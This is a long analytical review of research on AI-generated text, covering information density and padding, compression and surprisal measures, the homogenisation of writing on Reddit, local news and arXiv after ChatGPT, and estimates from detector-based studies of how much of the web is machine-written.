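Models often write more than people, but their texts are not always longer or more repetitive, two traits people often treat as proof that a text has little content. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that peer reviews by 12 models averaged 194 to 516 words, against 155 for human reviewers. The models' reviews also had lower type-token ratios, which can look like repetition, but their length alone could explain the difference. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), the models' texts averaged 466 words and the human ones 273, yet the models scored 12% higher on MATTR, a type-token ratio corrected for length. Models sometimes write less than people. The research abstracts in *LLM or Human?* (2026) averaged 189 tokens when researchers wrote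 them, 175 when a model did, and 143 when a model rewrote the human version.

An invented library notice shows how length, repetition and density differ. Here is a plain version:

> The library closes on 3 March for roof repairs and reopens on 14 April. Until then, you can return your books at the town hall.

And a padded one:

> Libraries play a vital role in bringing communities together, and ours is no exception. As part of an ongoing commitment to a safe and welcoming space, the library will close on 3 March for essential roof repairs. We understand that change can be challenging, and we truly value your patience. The doors will open once again on 14 April. In the meantime, you can return your books at the town hall, ensuring that every reader stays connected to what matters.

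The plain notice and the padded one both give a borrower four useful facts: the closing date, the reason, the reopening date and where to return books. The plain notice uses 25 words, or 16 distinct claims per 100 words, while the padded one uses 80, or 5 per 100.

The padded notice is hardly repetitive, since only short words such as "the" and "your" recur. If the library printed the plain notice twice, the text would be very repetitive, but at 8 claims per 100 words it would still be denser than the padded version. A ten-page guide to the library's collections could be both long and dense.

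These counts depend on a judgement about what is worth knowing. The padded notice makes at least six other statements, such as that change can be challenging. Including those brings its total to ten claims, or 12.5 per 100 words, and removes most of the difference.

### Measuring density by machine

A program can't easily make that judgement, so automatic measures use a simpler substitute, often compression. A program such as gzip shrinks a file by replacing repeated strings with short references to an earlier copy. The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, compared human and model texts of about 480 words and found that the models' texts typically compressed to a smaller fraction of their original size.

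Hadad and colleagues also built documents by drawing words at random, and these compressed least of all. If compression measured information density, these meaningless texts would be the most informative in the study. Compression also misses padding. Gzip would remove most of a second copy of the plain library notice but little of the padded notice, because the padded notice's empty sentences are all different. Hadad and colleagues warn against treating compression as a measure of quality or meaning. The gap they found between machine and human text also depends on length. It widened after about 20 sentences, and in short social media posts the machine text compressed slightly less than the human text.

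Surprisal measures how unexpected each word is to a language model:

surprisal = −log P(word | preceding words)

With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of information and a word with a probability of 1/8 carries 3. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found significantly lower uncertainty in the endings that models wrote for stories than in the writers' own endings. The same model wrote the machine ending and scored both endings, which favours that result. But surprising words aren't always useful, since a wrong date in the library notice could be more surprising than the right one. Researchers also disagree on how to interpret the measure. Information theory usually treats a higher average as a sign of higher density, but Shaib and colleagues treat it as a sign of lower density.

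Linguists often judge density by grammar, and by that standard models write more densely than people. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave models about 500 words of a human text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared these with the author's own next 500. GPT-4o used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often as the human authors. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) describes ChatGPT's essays as highly dense. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) found model text denser than both student reports and expert articles.

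Reinhart and colleagues call the models' prose informationally dense, but they mean grammatical density, which is how much a writer packs into each phrase, whatever the content is worth. Readers who complain about slop mean something different by "dense", so the two claims need not conflict. Reinhart and colleagues also suspect that GPT-4o tends to write "grandiose, if hollow, summative sentences".

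Idea density, one of the measures Shaib and colleagues use, has the same weakness. It approximates the number of ideas by counting verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions, with some adjustments, and divides by the number of words. In a rough count without the adjustments or the helper verbs "can" and "will", the plain notice has 10 such words out of 25 (40%) and the padded notice has 38 out of 80 (47.5%), so the padded notice scores as denser.

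*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from the grammatical studies. Models reuse four-word sequences more than people do, and the paper infers that a person would probably express more ideas than a model in the same number of words. This assumes that two passages make the same claim if and only if they use the same wording. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is coarse, and the two library notices contradict it, since they give the same facts in different words.

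Counting facts is a more direct way to measure information density. In a test described in *OmniThink* (2025), GPT-4o wrote 500-word articles from 20, 30, 40 or 50 separate facts, or 4 to 10 facts per 100 words. Three volunteers preferred the denser articles, giving them average scores of 1.0, 2.1, 3.1 and 3.8 respectively. The sample is very small, but the same model wrote every article, so differences in style are a less likely explanation. Counting facts in human and machine texts written for the same purpose would be better evidence about slop than measuring compression or grammar.

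### The cost to the reader

Another way to study the problem is through reading time, which reflects the effort a text demands. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles, with instructions to keep all the facts and add none.

| Average per article | Human original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 511.2 | 496.4 |
| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 |
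| Predicted reading time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms |
| Predicted total reading time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s |

If the model followed its instructions, the rewrites were slightly denser than the originals. Their words were longer and rarer, which slows reading, but also more predictable (6.5% lower in surprisal), which speeds it up. Overall, each word took slightly longer to read, but each article took slightly less time.

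A program trained on eye-tracking recordings predicted the reading times in this study, and nobody read the articles themselves. The program's typical error on new texts was 15 to 16 milliseconds per word, more than four times the difference in the table. Averaging over hundreds of articles reduces random error, but the program learned from people reading newspaper articles, an Agatha Christie novel and encyclopedia-style texts, so it could consistently misjudge machine prose. The instructions also ruled out the padding that people complain about, so the result may not hold for articles that a model writes from a one-line request.

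Experiments with readers confirm that wording affects reading effort. In *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026) steered a model towards easier or harder text and tracked people's eyes as they read. Reading times and perceived difficulty changed as intended, mostly because of features that affect how readers process individual words.

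Harder words don't always make a text seem less clear. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from research papers. The new versions had longer words and fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", a rough sign of denser text. Twenty researchers compared 200 of the new versions with the originals and generally found the new versions clearer. But the prompts often asked for clarity, and the readers were specialists who could cope with technical prose.

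### When redundancy helps

Readers sometimes need a text to be less dense. Engineers have known since Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s that redundancy protects a message against noise. Redundancy may also make language easier to learn. *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) cites experiments in which people learned an artificial language more easily when its case markings repeated information the words already gave.

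Human writers repeat themselves too, and *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) considers whether they do so in case readers miss something. Suppose a borrower has a one in five chance of overlooking each sentence. If two sentences give the closing date and the chances are independent, the risk of missing it falls to one in 25. Printing the plain notice twice might be sensible, even though it halves the density. The filler in the padded notice doesn't reduce this risk, because it repeats none of the four facts.

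Redundancy can slow people down even when it looks useful. *When redundancy is useful* (2019) discusses descriptions with more detail than a listener needs, such as "the big purple stapler" where "the purple stapler" would do. These extra words help in some experiments and hinder in others. The paper also notes that reading time rises with surprisal, so simple, predictable prose can be quick to read for its length.

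Padding on the web is older than ChatGPT. Companies earn money when search engines rank their pages highly, and a traditional way to try to raise a page's rank is keyword stuffing, which means cramming the page with search terms. Madler (2026), who works at the search-marketing firm Sitefire, notes in *SlopShape* that Google's policy against mass-produced pages applies whether people or machines make them. Several of the experts in the slop survey recognised slop in human writing, including marketing copy, rambling prose that needed an editor, and school essays full of the same transition words.

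Machine text should therefore be compared with the human writing it replaces, which is often far from the best. Madler collected 2,250 company blog posts from before ChatGPT, inferred a brief from each, and had five models write new posts from the briefs. The new posts were slightly longer than the originals, averaging 1,064 to 1,541 words depending on the model. Madler studied their structure and did not count their facts. But a brief contains less information than the original post, so a model that writes a longer post from it has to add general knowledge, invented details or filler.

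## Reddit stories, local news and research abstracts before and after ChatGPT

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 880,000 texts in seven datasets to find out whether writing has become more alike. Three datasets cover writing on a website over time, and the other four pair texts with facts about their writers. The final version of the paper, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026.

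### Three websites, month by month

The Reddit dataset contains 318,490 stories of at least 200 words from r/WritingPrompts, a forum where users write fiction in reply to someone else's idea. The Patch dataset contains 379,583 articles by 19,584 contributors to a network of local news sites in the United States. The third dataset contains 80,238 abstracts in computational linguistics and computer vision from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. All three datasets begin in January 2018. The Reddit and arXiv data run to November 2024, but the Patch data end in November 2023, only a year after ChatGPT's release.

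For each text, Sourati and colleagues computed five features of complexity. The right-hand column applies them to the first resident's complaint about the bus.

| Feature | What it measures | "The bus is late and the bus is full" |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | Different words divided by all words | 0.67 |
| Hapax legomena | Words that occur only once | 3 |
| Simpson index | Chance that two words picked at random are the same | 0.08 |
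| Shannon entropy | How hard it is to guess a word picked at random from the text | 2.5 bits |
| Dependency length | Average distance between grammatically linked words | 2.1 words, in one common scheme |

They then took all of a site's texts from one month, computed the variance of each feature, and averaged the five variances. A low average means the month's texts were similar in complexity, though they could still differ in topic, wording and opinion.

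The average of the features rose after ChatGPT's release while their variance fell, so the lower variance doesn't mean that the writing became simpler. "The finding isn't that writing got simpler; what was reduced was the diversity," Sourati says in *Is AI making everyone's writing the same?* (Medzerian, 2026). Scimex's press summary, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), mistakenly describes the study as showing that heavier use of language models reduced complexity.

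### A sudden drop or a changed trend

ChatGPT could have lowered the variance at once or bent its trend more gradually. Sourati and colleagues separate the two with this model:

variance = a + b₁ × Time + b₂ × ONSET + b₃ × POST

Time counts from the start of the data, so b₁ is the slope before ChatGPT. ONSET is 0 before the release and 1 afterwards, so b₂ is the immediate jump. POST is 0 until the release and counts the time since then, so b₃ is the change in slope. The slope after the release is b₁ + b₃.

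| | Slope before | Jump at release | Change in slope | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | −0.0002 (p = 0.106) | +0.416 (p = 0.102) | −0.0021 (p < 0.001) | −0.0023 |
| Patch | +0.0003 (p = 0.001) | −1.405 (p < 0.001) | −0.0022 (p = 0.049) | −0.0019 |
| arXiv | −0.0008 (p < 0.001) | −0.043 (p = 0.699) | −0.0014 (p < 0.001) | −0.0022 |

After ChatGPT's release, the variance declined on all three sites, and faster than the earlier trend predicted. This shared decline across fiction, news and science is the study's best observational evidence.

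The evidence for a sudden drop is much weaker. The paper's discussion describes a sharp fall when ChatGPT appeared, but only Patch had one, and the estimate for Reddit is an increase. A large drop at Patch within weeks is also hard to attribute to ChatGPT, since few contributors can have adopted it by then. A change in what the site published, or in who wrote for it, would look the same in the data.

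On arXiv, the variance had been falling for years before ChatGPT's release, just as the prose of CHI papers had already been drifting. After the release, it fell nearly three times as fast. But the model assumes that the earlier decline would have continued in a straight line, so if the decline was already speeding up for some other reason, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would include that acceleration.

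### Does the use of AI predict the decline?

To connect the decline with actual use, Sourati and colleagues estimated the share of each month's texts that a model had written. They used Binoculars, a detector based on perplexity, and then ran a Granger test, which compares two forecasts of the variance. One forecast uses only the variance in earlier months. The other adds the AI share in those months:

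v(t) = a + b₁v(t−1) + … + bₖv(t−k) + c₁u(t−1) + … + cₖu(t−k)

Here v is the variance, u is the AI share and k is the number of earlier months in the forecast. If the c terms improve the forecast by more than chance would, researchers say that u "Granger-causes" v. Despite the name, the test shows only that u helps to predict v. An influx of new users could raise the AI share first and lower the variance later. The test would then be positive even if AI had no effect on the variance.

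The AI share helped predict variance on arXiv (k = 5, p = 0.036) and Reddit (k = 20, p = 0.002) but not on Patch (k = 20, p = 0.114). A nonlinear version of the test gave the same pattern.

The Reddit result is less reliable than its p-value makes it look. With 20 earlier months of both the AI share and the variance, plus a constant, the formula has 41 coefficients, and the test had only 62 usable months for estimating them. Of those months, 38 came before ChatGPT, when almost anything the detector flagged must have been a false alarm. Sourati and colleagues take the 20 months as a sign that Reddit's users adopted AI more slowly than researchers did. But slow adoption would delay both series together, because the test uses the AI share on Reddit itself and a machine-written story affects the variance in the month someone posts it.

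The Patch result does not show that news writing resisted the trend either. Its F statistic, which measures how much the forecast improved, was 2.30, close to the 2.55 for arXiv, but Patch had far fewer months of data beyond what the test required. Sourati and colleagues suggest that editorial standards may have protected news writing, but they chose Patch partly because its contributors write under looser rules than journalists at larger outlets.

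On benchmarks, Binoculars detects more than 95% of machine text and wrongly flags less than 1% of human text. Its accuracy on mixed text is less clear, and Visokay and colleagues found that a detector's error rate can be much higher on ordinary web pages than on benchmarks. This weakness affects only the Granger test, because the changed trends in the table were measured without a detector.

### Rewriting the same texts

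The second part of the study removes the problem of timing. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. One main instruction was to rephrase the text. The other was to use the best syntax and grammar and make any other necessary revisions.

The variance in complexity fell significantly in ten of the 12 comparisons, one for each combination of two sources, three models and two instructions. The paper gives the range of reductions as 21 to 50%, though one significant reduction works out to 18% from the figures in its table. The largest reduction was from 0.0091 to 0.0045, when Llama rephrased Reddit stories. But the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111 when Llama corrected the grammar of abstracts.

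Results were less consistent for other kinds of writing. With the same models and instructions, speeches from the US Congress lost 23 to 58% of their variance. Student essays lost none when GPT-3.5 rewrote them. Facebook posts became more varied in complexity when GPT-3.5 was told to use plain language or sound more natural. Rewriting usually makes texts more alike on this measure, but the paper's supplement goes too far in calling the effect insensitive to the wording of the request.

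The rewrites mostly kept the meaning. In 87% of cases, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite was above 0.95. Four members of the team also compared 20 pairs of Reddit texts and rated their similarity of content at 2.97 out of 3 on average, but this check was small and the raters had a stake in the result. A rewrite that keeps the content can also lose the voice. In one story, a captive strapped to a chair can still twist a little. In the academic version, this becomes "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained".

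Rewriting every text with one model also differs greatly from what happens on a website. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) studied traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts and found that rewriting the abstracts with a model weakened these traces more than they had weakened in the years since ChatGPT's release. It treats the rewriting results as an upper bound on the effect of current practice, since many authors don't use a model and others use one only for a few passages.

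Partial use can even push the variance up. If a share p of the texts has gone through a model, the variance of the whole collection is:

(1 − p) × V₁ + p × V₂ + p(1 − p) × d²

V₁ is the variance of the untouched texts, V₂ is the variance of the rewritten texts, and d is the difference between their averages. If V₁ is 1, V₂ is 0.7 and d is 1, the variance falls by 30% when everyone uses the model. When only a fifth of writers use it, the variance rises by 10%, to 0.8 + 0.14 + 0.16 = 1.10, because the site now has two distinct groups of texts. With these values, the variance stays above its starting point until 70% of the texts have gone through the model.

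If model-assisted texts have the same average as human ones, even light use of models lowers the variance. Shan and colleagues found that edited texts come close to the human average for vocabulary variety, but generated texts do not. Widespread polishing could therefore produce a decline like the one on Reddit and arXiv, while a modest number of fully generated texts might have the opposite effect. The rewriting experiment makes the proposed cause plausible but doesn't show that it was large enough to explain the decline.

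### Guessing who wrote a text

Word choice carries faint signals of a writer's age, politics and personality. To test whether these signals remain after rewriting, Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess such traits from original texts, then ran them on rewritten versions. They used congressional speeches labeled with the speaker's age, gender and party, student essays with personality scores, Facebook posts with responses to a questionnaire on moral values, and essays by 57 online workers with responses to an empathy questionnaire.

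The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a group's members that a program finds with the share of its picks that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Trait | Random guessing | Original text | Rewritten text | Share of the advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.578 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.541 | 0.657 | 0.603 | 47% |
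| Party | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.514 | 0.658 | 0.602 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 | 36% |

The programs were only 11 to 20 points better than guessing to begin with, and the paper puts their average loss at about six points. On age, they lost nearly all of their advantage.

The errors were also systematic. Once texts had been rewritten, the programs more often classified their authors as older, male or Democratic, and rated them as having stronger moral concerns and less empathy. The shift towards Democrats was among the largest.

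The programs were trained only on original texts, so they may have failed partly because the rewritten style was unfamiliar. A program trained on rewritten texts might detect some of the signals these programs missed, which would mean that the rewriting had changed those signals but not erased them.

Sourati and colleagues partly address this by checking known links between words and traits directly in the rewritten texts. Some links weakened. The gap between how often men and women used negative emotion words shrank from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations. Other links were lost mostly because small drops took them below the threshold for statistical significance. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns, for example, went from 0.064, which was significant, to 0.055, which was not. The link between neuroticism and negative emotion words, one of the stronger ones at 0.190, remained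 intact.

### Text length and newcomers

The decline on the three websites may also have occurred because the texts became more similar in length. Entropy, the type-token ratio and the number of words that occur once all depend on length. A nine-word message can have at most 3.2 bits of entropy, while a 200-word story can have up to 7.6. If very short and very long texts become rarer, the variance of these features falls even if the writing doesn't change in other ways. Sourati and colleagues describe no correction for this.

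In *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, Liu (2026) withdraws the finding about conservative Reddit users that Liu and Shu traced to comment length. Part of the original evidence was that the monthly spread of word entropy had narrowed, especially among conservatives. That spread followed the spread of comment lengths almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 for conservatives and 0.96 for progressives. Once Liu removed the effect of length from each comment, the spread of entropy showed no change over time.

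The distortion may be smaller in Sourati and colleagues' data, because their Reddit stories have a minimum length and abstracts seldom vary in length as much as forum comments do. The variance of dependency length also fell, and that feature depends less directly on text length. Repeating the analysis with length held constant would show how much of the decline remains.

Liu also repeated the main analysis on the full set of comments, using the mpnet encoder and Liu and Shu's correction for length. The conservative shift at ChatGPT's release shrank from 0.96 standard deviations to 0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.48. Liu then tried every date from April 2019 to October 2025 as the turning point. The shift at ChatGPT's release ranked at the 64th percentile, which means that many other dates gave a larger one.

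The result is less clear if the series starts in 2021. Similarity in r/AskConservatives then shifts upwards by 0.61 standard deviations among right-wing users and 0.85 among left-wing users, with no significant shift for either group in r/AskALiberal. Something may have made writing in r/AskConservatives more uniform among both groups. Liu's test could reliably detect a difference between the groups only if it were very large, about 3.5 standard deviations, so a smaller one remains possible.

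The clearest convergence in these forums happened before ChatGPT. Between 2019 and 2022, the squared distance between the average left-wing and right-wing comment fell from 0.0145 to 0.0018 in r/AskConservatives and from 0.0080 to 0.0025 in r/AskALiberal. Liu doesn't know why. People can evidently come to write more like their opponents without a chatbot, so any decline in variety after November 2022 may not be due to ChatGPT.

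Changes in membership are one possible cause of such shifts. People who first posted after December 2022 wrote 73% of the later comments in r/AskConservatives, and newcomers' comments were slightly more alike than those of established users. A forum can therefore become more uniform even if none of its members change how they write. Sourati and colleagues compare whole months of text without following individual writers, so they can't separate changes in membership from changes in how individuals write.

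### Following individual writers

Liu did follow individuals, by measuring how similar each author's comments were to everyone else's in the same group. After ChatGPT's release, the same authors' comments became slightly less similar to the rest in three of the four groups and did not change significantly in the fourth. If models were making established users write more alike, their comments should have become more similar.

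In *Writing in Symbiosis*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Doshi and Li also found that writers had not all changed in the same way. They present the paper as a study of creative writing, but their data are computer science preprints and messages from the chat platform Discord. They describe a "Dual-Track Evolution" in which themes converge while styles diverge.

To score how AI-like a text is, Doshi and Li trained a small model, GPT-2 Medium, only on text from before 2022 and compared its predictions with those of the much larger and newer Llama 3 8B. Text counts as AI-like if the newer model predicts it well and the older one predicts it badly. They then measured how 2,100 Discord users had changed on this score and several simpler measures, and used a program to sort the users into clusters.

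The program found three clusters. The "Adopters" (18%) had moved towards the AI-like style, and the "Resistors" (21%) had kept their distance from it or moved away. The "Pragmatists" (41%) had changed their style moderately but wrote more about AI. The remaining fifth didn't fit any cluster. Doshi and Li didn't ask the users about their intentions or whether they used a model, so we don't know if the changes were deliberate, as the names imply.

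The average score rose by 23% on Discord and 15% in the preprints during early 2023. It later fell from those peaks by 18% and 12%, leaving both within about 2% of where they began. Doshi and Li think people were avoiding a style that had gained a bad reputation. The timing fits the decline of well-known marker words in early 2024.

Their score may be high partly because a text is new, since a model trained on nothing after 2021 will do poorly on any recent slang, product or event. Doshi and Li controlled for topic, which should remove some of this effect. The convergence of themes they report means only that people mentioned AI more often after ChatGPT came out, which they could do while discussing as many other subjects as before.

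Even if the three clusters are real, they don't rule out homogenisation. Suppose three writers score 2, 5 and 8 on a scale of machine-likeness. The first moves towards machine style, to 4, the second stays at 5, and the third moves away, to 6. The variance still falls from 6 to 0.67. Doshi and Li measured how each writer changed, while Sourati and colleagues measured the spread of a whole month's texts, so both could be right, even about computing preprints, which both teams studied.

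## A sample of the open web: what the public expects and what was found

The stories, local news and abstracts that Sourati and colleagues studied come from only three websites. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied the open web in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They estimated how much new text is written by language models, asked Americans how they thought this was affecting the web, and tested those beliefs on the pages they had collected.

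### Sampling the web and choosing a detector

The pages come from the Wayback Machine, the non-profit Internet Archive's collection of dated copies of web pages. Dolezal and colleagues drew 33 monthly samples between August 2022 and May 2025, aiming for 10,000 addresses a month. They took one page per host, which is roughly one per website, so large sites count no more than small ones. They kept only English text and used only each page's longest paragraph, dropping the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. A page counts as new when the Archive first stores it, which may be some time after it went online.

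They then compared four detectors on texts of different lengths, in five languages, from several models, and with and without surrounding web-page code. Binoculars, the detector behind Sourati and colleagues' Granger test, detected every GPT-4o text in plain form but only 88.6% of the same texts inside web-page code. It was also less reliable on text from Anthropic's Claude. Pangram v3, a commercial detector, made no errors on texts of more than 50 words, except that it missed the output of two OpenAI models that predate chatbots. They chose Pangram for its accuracy and because it has a separate category for AI-assisted text.

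These tests were small, with 20 machine texts and 20 human ones in each length band, and a perfect score on 20 texts is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%. But larger tests support the choice. Visokay and colleagues ran the newer Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. He and Govindan (2026) tested Pangram in *DeGenTWeb* on 660 machine-written blog posts and 660 web pages from 2014, and it classified all 1,320 correctly. Binoculars would have misclassified at least 37.5% of them.

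Dolezal and colleagues used Pangram v3 to estimate that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up from roughly zero before ChatGPT.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Three other large studies give different figures. All three used Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes a new snapshot of the public web about once a month. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a 2026 study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues for the Pew Research Center, sampled 490,000 English pages. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages. The third study, by He and Govindan, classified 117,069 whole sites, using 15 pages from each, to find those where a model had written most of the text.

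| Study | What it counts | Date | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, one per site | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language, with at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | 23.6% |
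| He and Govindan | New English sites with mostly AI-generated text | January to July 2026 | At least 20.9% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between new pages and all pages. Dolezal and colleagues measured new pages, while Visokay and colleagues measured all existing pages, including some untouched since 2010. If 60% of pages are older than ChatGPT and models wrote 35% of the rest, then models wrote only 14% of all pages. In a single snapshot, the Pew study put the share at 10% for all pages and 35% for those known to be recent. But only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and the Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset of the web.

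Visokay and colleagues estimated the share at 32.8% for pages entirely in English and 17.0% for pages with no English, although the second figure is less certain because detectors work less well in other languages. Taking one page per site also gives more weight to small sites, which contain more machine text. To measure this, Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. The share rose steadily from 11.6% in the most central group, which includes WordPress.org and the European Union's site, to 27.5% in the least central, which consists largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites.

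The two least central groups hold 70.5% of the pages and account for 78.8% of the growth in machine text since late 2021, so their share of the growth is only somewhat larger than their share of the pages. Readers do come across such sites. In 43.8% of the 10,000 how-to searches that He and Govindan ran on Bing in 2025, the first ten results included at least one site with mostly AI-generated text.

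Differences in age and language don't fully explain why the Pew study found 10% and Visokay and colleagues found 23.6%. Both studies covered pages of every age and relied mainly on the same free version of Pangram. Visokay and colleagues note that they excluded very short pages, and estimate that their detector would flag 13 to 19% of all English pages. They say this range brackets Pew's 10%, but 10% is below it.

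Part of the remaining gap probably comes from how each team set the detector. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT in the Pew study and 4.5% of the English ones in the study by Visokay and colleagues. The Pew estimate was not corrected for false alarms or missed texts, while the other was corrected for both. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human pages and catches 72% of machine-written ones, as it did on one benchmark, the correction formula given earlier raises Pew's 10% to 12.7%, which would close only a little of the gap.

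The estimate of 23.6% is also less certain than its 95% interval of 22.9 to 24.4% suggests. A detector may flag more pages because machine text has spread or because false alarms have become more common, and the data cannot fully separate the two. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the detectors' error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Assuming no change raised the estimate to 27.7%. In a small pilot that let the false-alarm rate keep drifting, the estimate fell to between 9 and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. Their second detector, Binoculars, did little to reduce this uncertainty because it flagged only 8 to 13% of the pages that Pangram flagged in the latest snapshots.

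Three of the four studies therefore depend heavily on one company's detectors, which makes their agreement about recent pages weaker confirmation than it looks. The study by He and Govindan is a more independent check because it used Binoculars, and it reduced that detector's errors by combining scores for 15 pages per site. It classified 25.0% of the sites first archived in the first half of 2025 as mostly AI-generated. This fits well with Dolezal and colleagues' 35%, which also includes AI-assisted text.

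He and Govindan's figure for 2026 is probably lower because their method missed AI-written text. It detected none of the 67 new sites they built with an updated AI tool from the website company Wix, and none of the sites they made with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram detected all the Wix sites, but using it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

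### What people believe and what the pages show

For the survey, Dolezal and colleagues recruited 853 adults in the United States, matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity. About 300 people rated each of six statements on a seven-point scale. For each belief, the researchers also calculated a monthly number from the web pages and correlated it with that month's share of machine text. A correlation of 1 means the two rose together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means they had no linear relationship.

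| Belief about the web | Agreed | What the researchers measured | Correlation with machine text | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual styles are giving way to a uniform voice | 83.0% | Shared three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| False information is more common | 75.1% | Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Writing is more sanitised and cheerful | 72.0% | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
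| Articles link less to outside sources | 69.9% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| The range of ideas and viewpoints is shrinking | 60.9% | Similarity of content, from embeddings | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Texts are longer but say less | 60.7% | File compression | −0.02 | 0.89 |

The levels of agreement are probably somewhat too high, because every statement described a bad effect of AI and people in surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. The reported shares for false information also contain a mistake, since they add up to 110% (75.1% agreeing, 14.3% neutral and 20.6% disagreeing).

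The choice of participants may have had the opposite effect. In this sample, 39.8% used AI tools daily, whereas Bestvater and colleagues cite a survey in which 24% of American adults used chatbots daily. Regular users were less pessimistic. Among participants who took a side, 76.2% of regular users agreed with the statements, compared with 88.3% of those who seldom or never used AI.

### Similar content and a cheerful tone

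The two significant results are unlikely to be due to chance from running six tests, since both p-values are below 0.008, which is 0.05 divided by six. Direct comparison also supports them. The average cosine similarity between two machine-written pages was 0.0701, a third higher than the 0.0526 for other pages. The average score for positive tone was 0.70 for machine text and 0.34 for the rest.

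Even so, the effect on the web as a whole is small. Both similarities are close to zero, because two web pages picked at random rarely have much in common. If models write 35% of pages, only about 12% of random pairs consist of two machine-written pages (0.35²). If mixed pairs are no more alike than pairs of human pages, the average similarity rises by about 4%, from 0.0526 to 0.0547.

The cause is also uncertain. Machine text became more common through most of the period, so anything else that rose between 2022 and 2025 would correlate with it. The samples include only four months from before ChatGPT's release, too few to show whether content was already becoming more alike. A change in text length could also have raised the similarity scores, as it did in the Reddit forums.

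Machine and human pages tend to be different kinds of page, which further weakens the comparison between them. He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive behind 79.6% of sites with mostly AI-generated text and 59.9% of other sites. Many belonged to businesses such as plumbers and clinics, and few were personal. A plumber's advertisement is likely to be cheerful and to resemble other plumbers' advertisements, whether a person or a model writes it. Comparing machine and human pages of the same kind would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

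Dolezal and colleagues also suggest that the range of acceptable opinion online may be narrowing. Their measure doesn't support this, because embeddings reflect a text's subject more than its point of view. A page in favour of a new bypass and a page against it can have very similar embeddings. The survey statement covered both ideas and viewpoints, so the result confirms at most half of what people believed.

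### Why the test of style settles little

People agreed most about style, but the researchers found no significant effect there. With only 33 months of data, though, a correlation must reach about 0.34 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would miss it about six times in ten. The 95% interval around the observed 0.24 runs from roughly −0.11 to 0.54, which includes both zero and 0.47, the correlation for content that the researchers treat as confirmed. These calculations assume that the months are independent, but neighbouring months usually resemble each other, so the data probably contain even less information.

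The paper is also inconsistent about what it measured. In the results, Dolezal and colleagues say they compared style embeddings. In the methods, they say they listed every sequence of three characters that occurs in the first 2,000 characters of each text, and compared the lists with the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = number of sequences in both texts / number of different sequences in either text

The graph caption for this result matches the methods, so this is probably what they did. The index takes little computation, but it is a poor measure of the uniform voice that people complain about. The phrases below are invented, and the count includes spaces.

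| Pair | Sequences in both | Different sequences in either | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not a park but a promise" and "not a school but a future" | 7 | 33 | 0.21 |
| "not a park but a promise" and "the park was a promise" | 12 | 27 | 0.44 |

The first pair shares a stock pattern but scores less than half as high as the second, which shares a subject and most of its words. The index also doesn't count how often a sequence occurs, so a page with twenty em dashes may score the same as a page with one.

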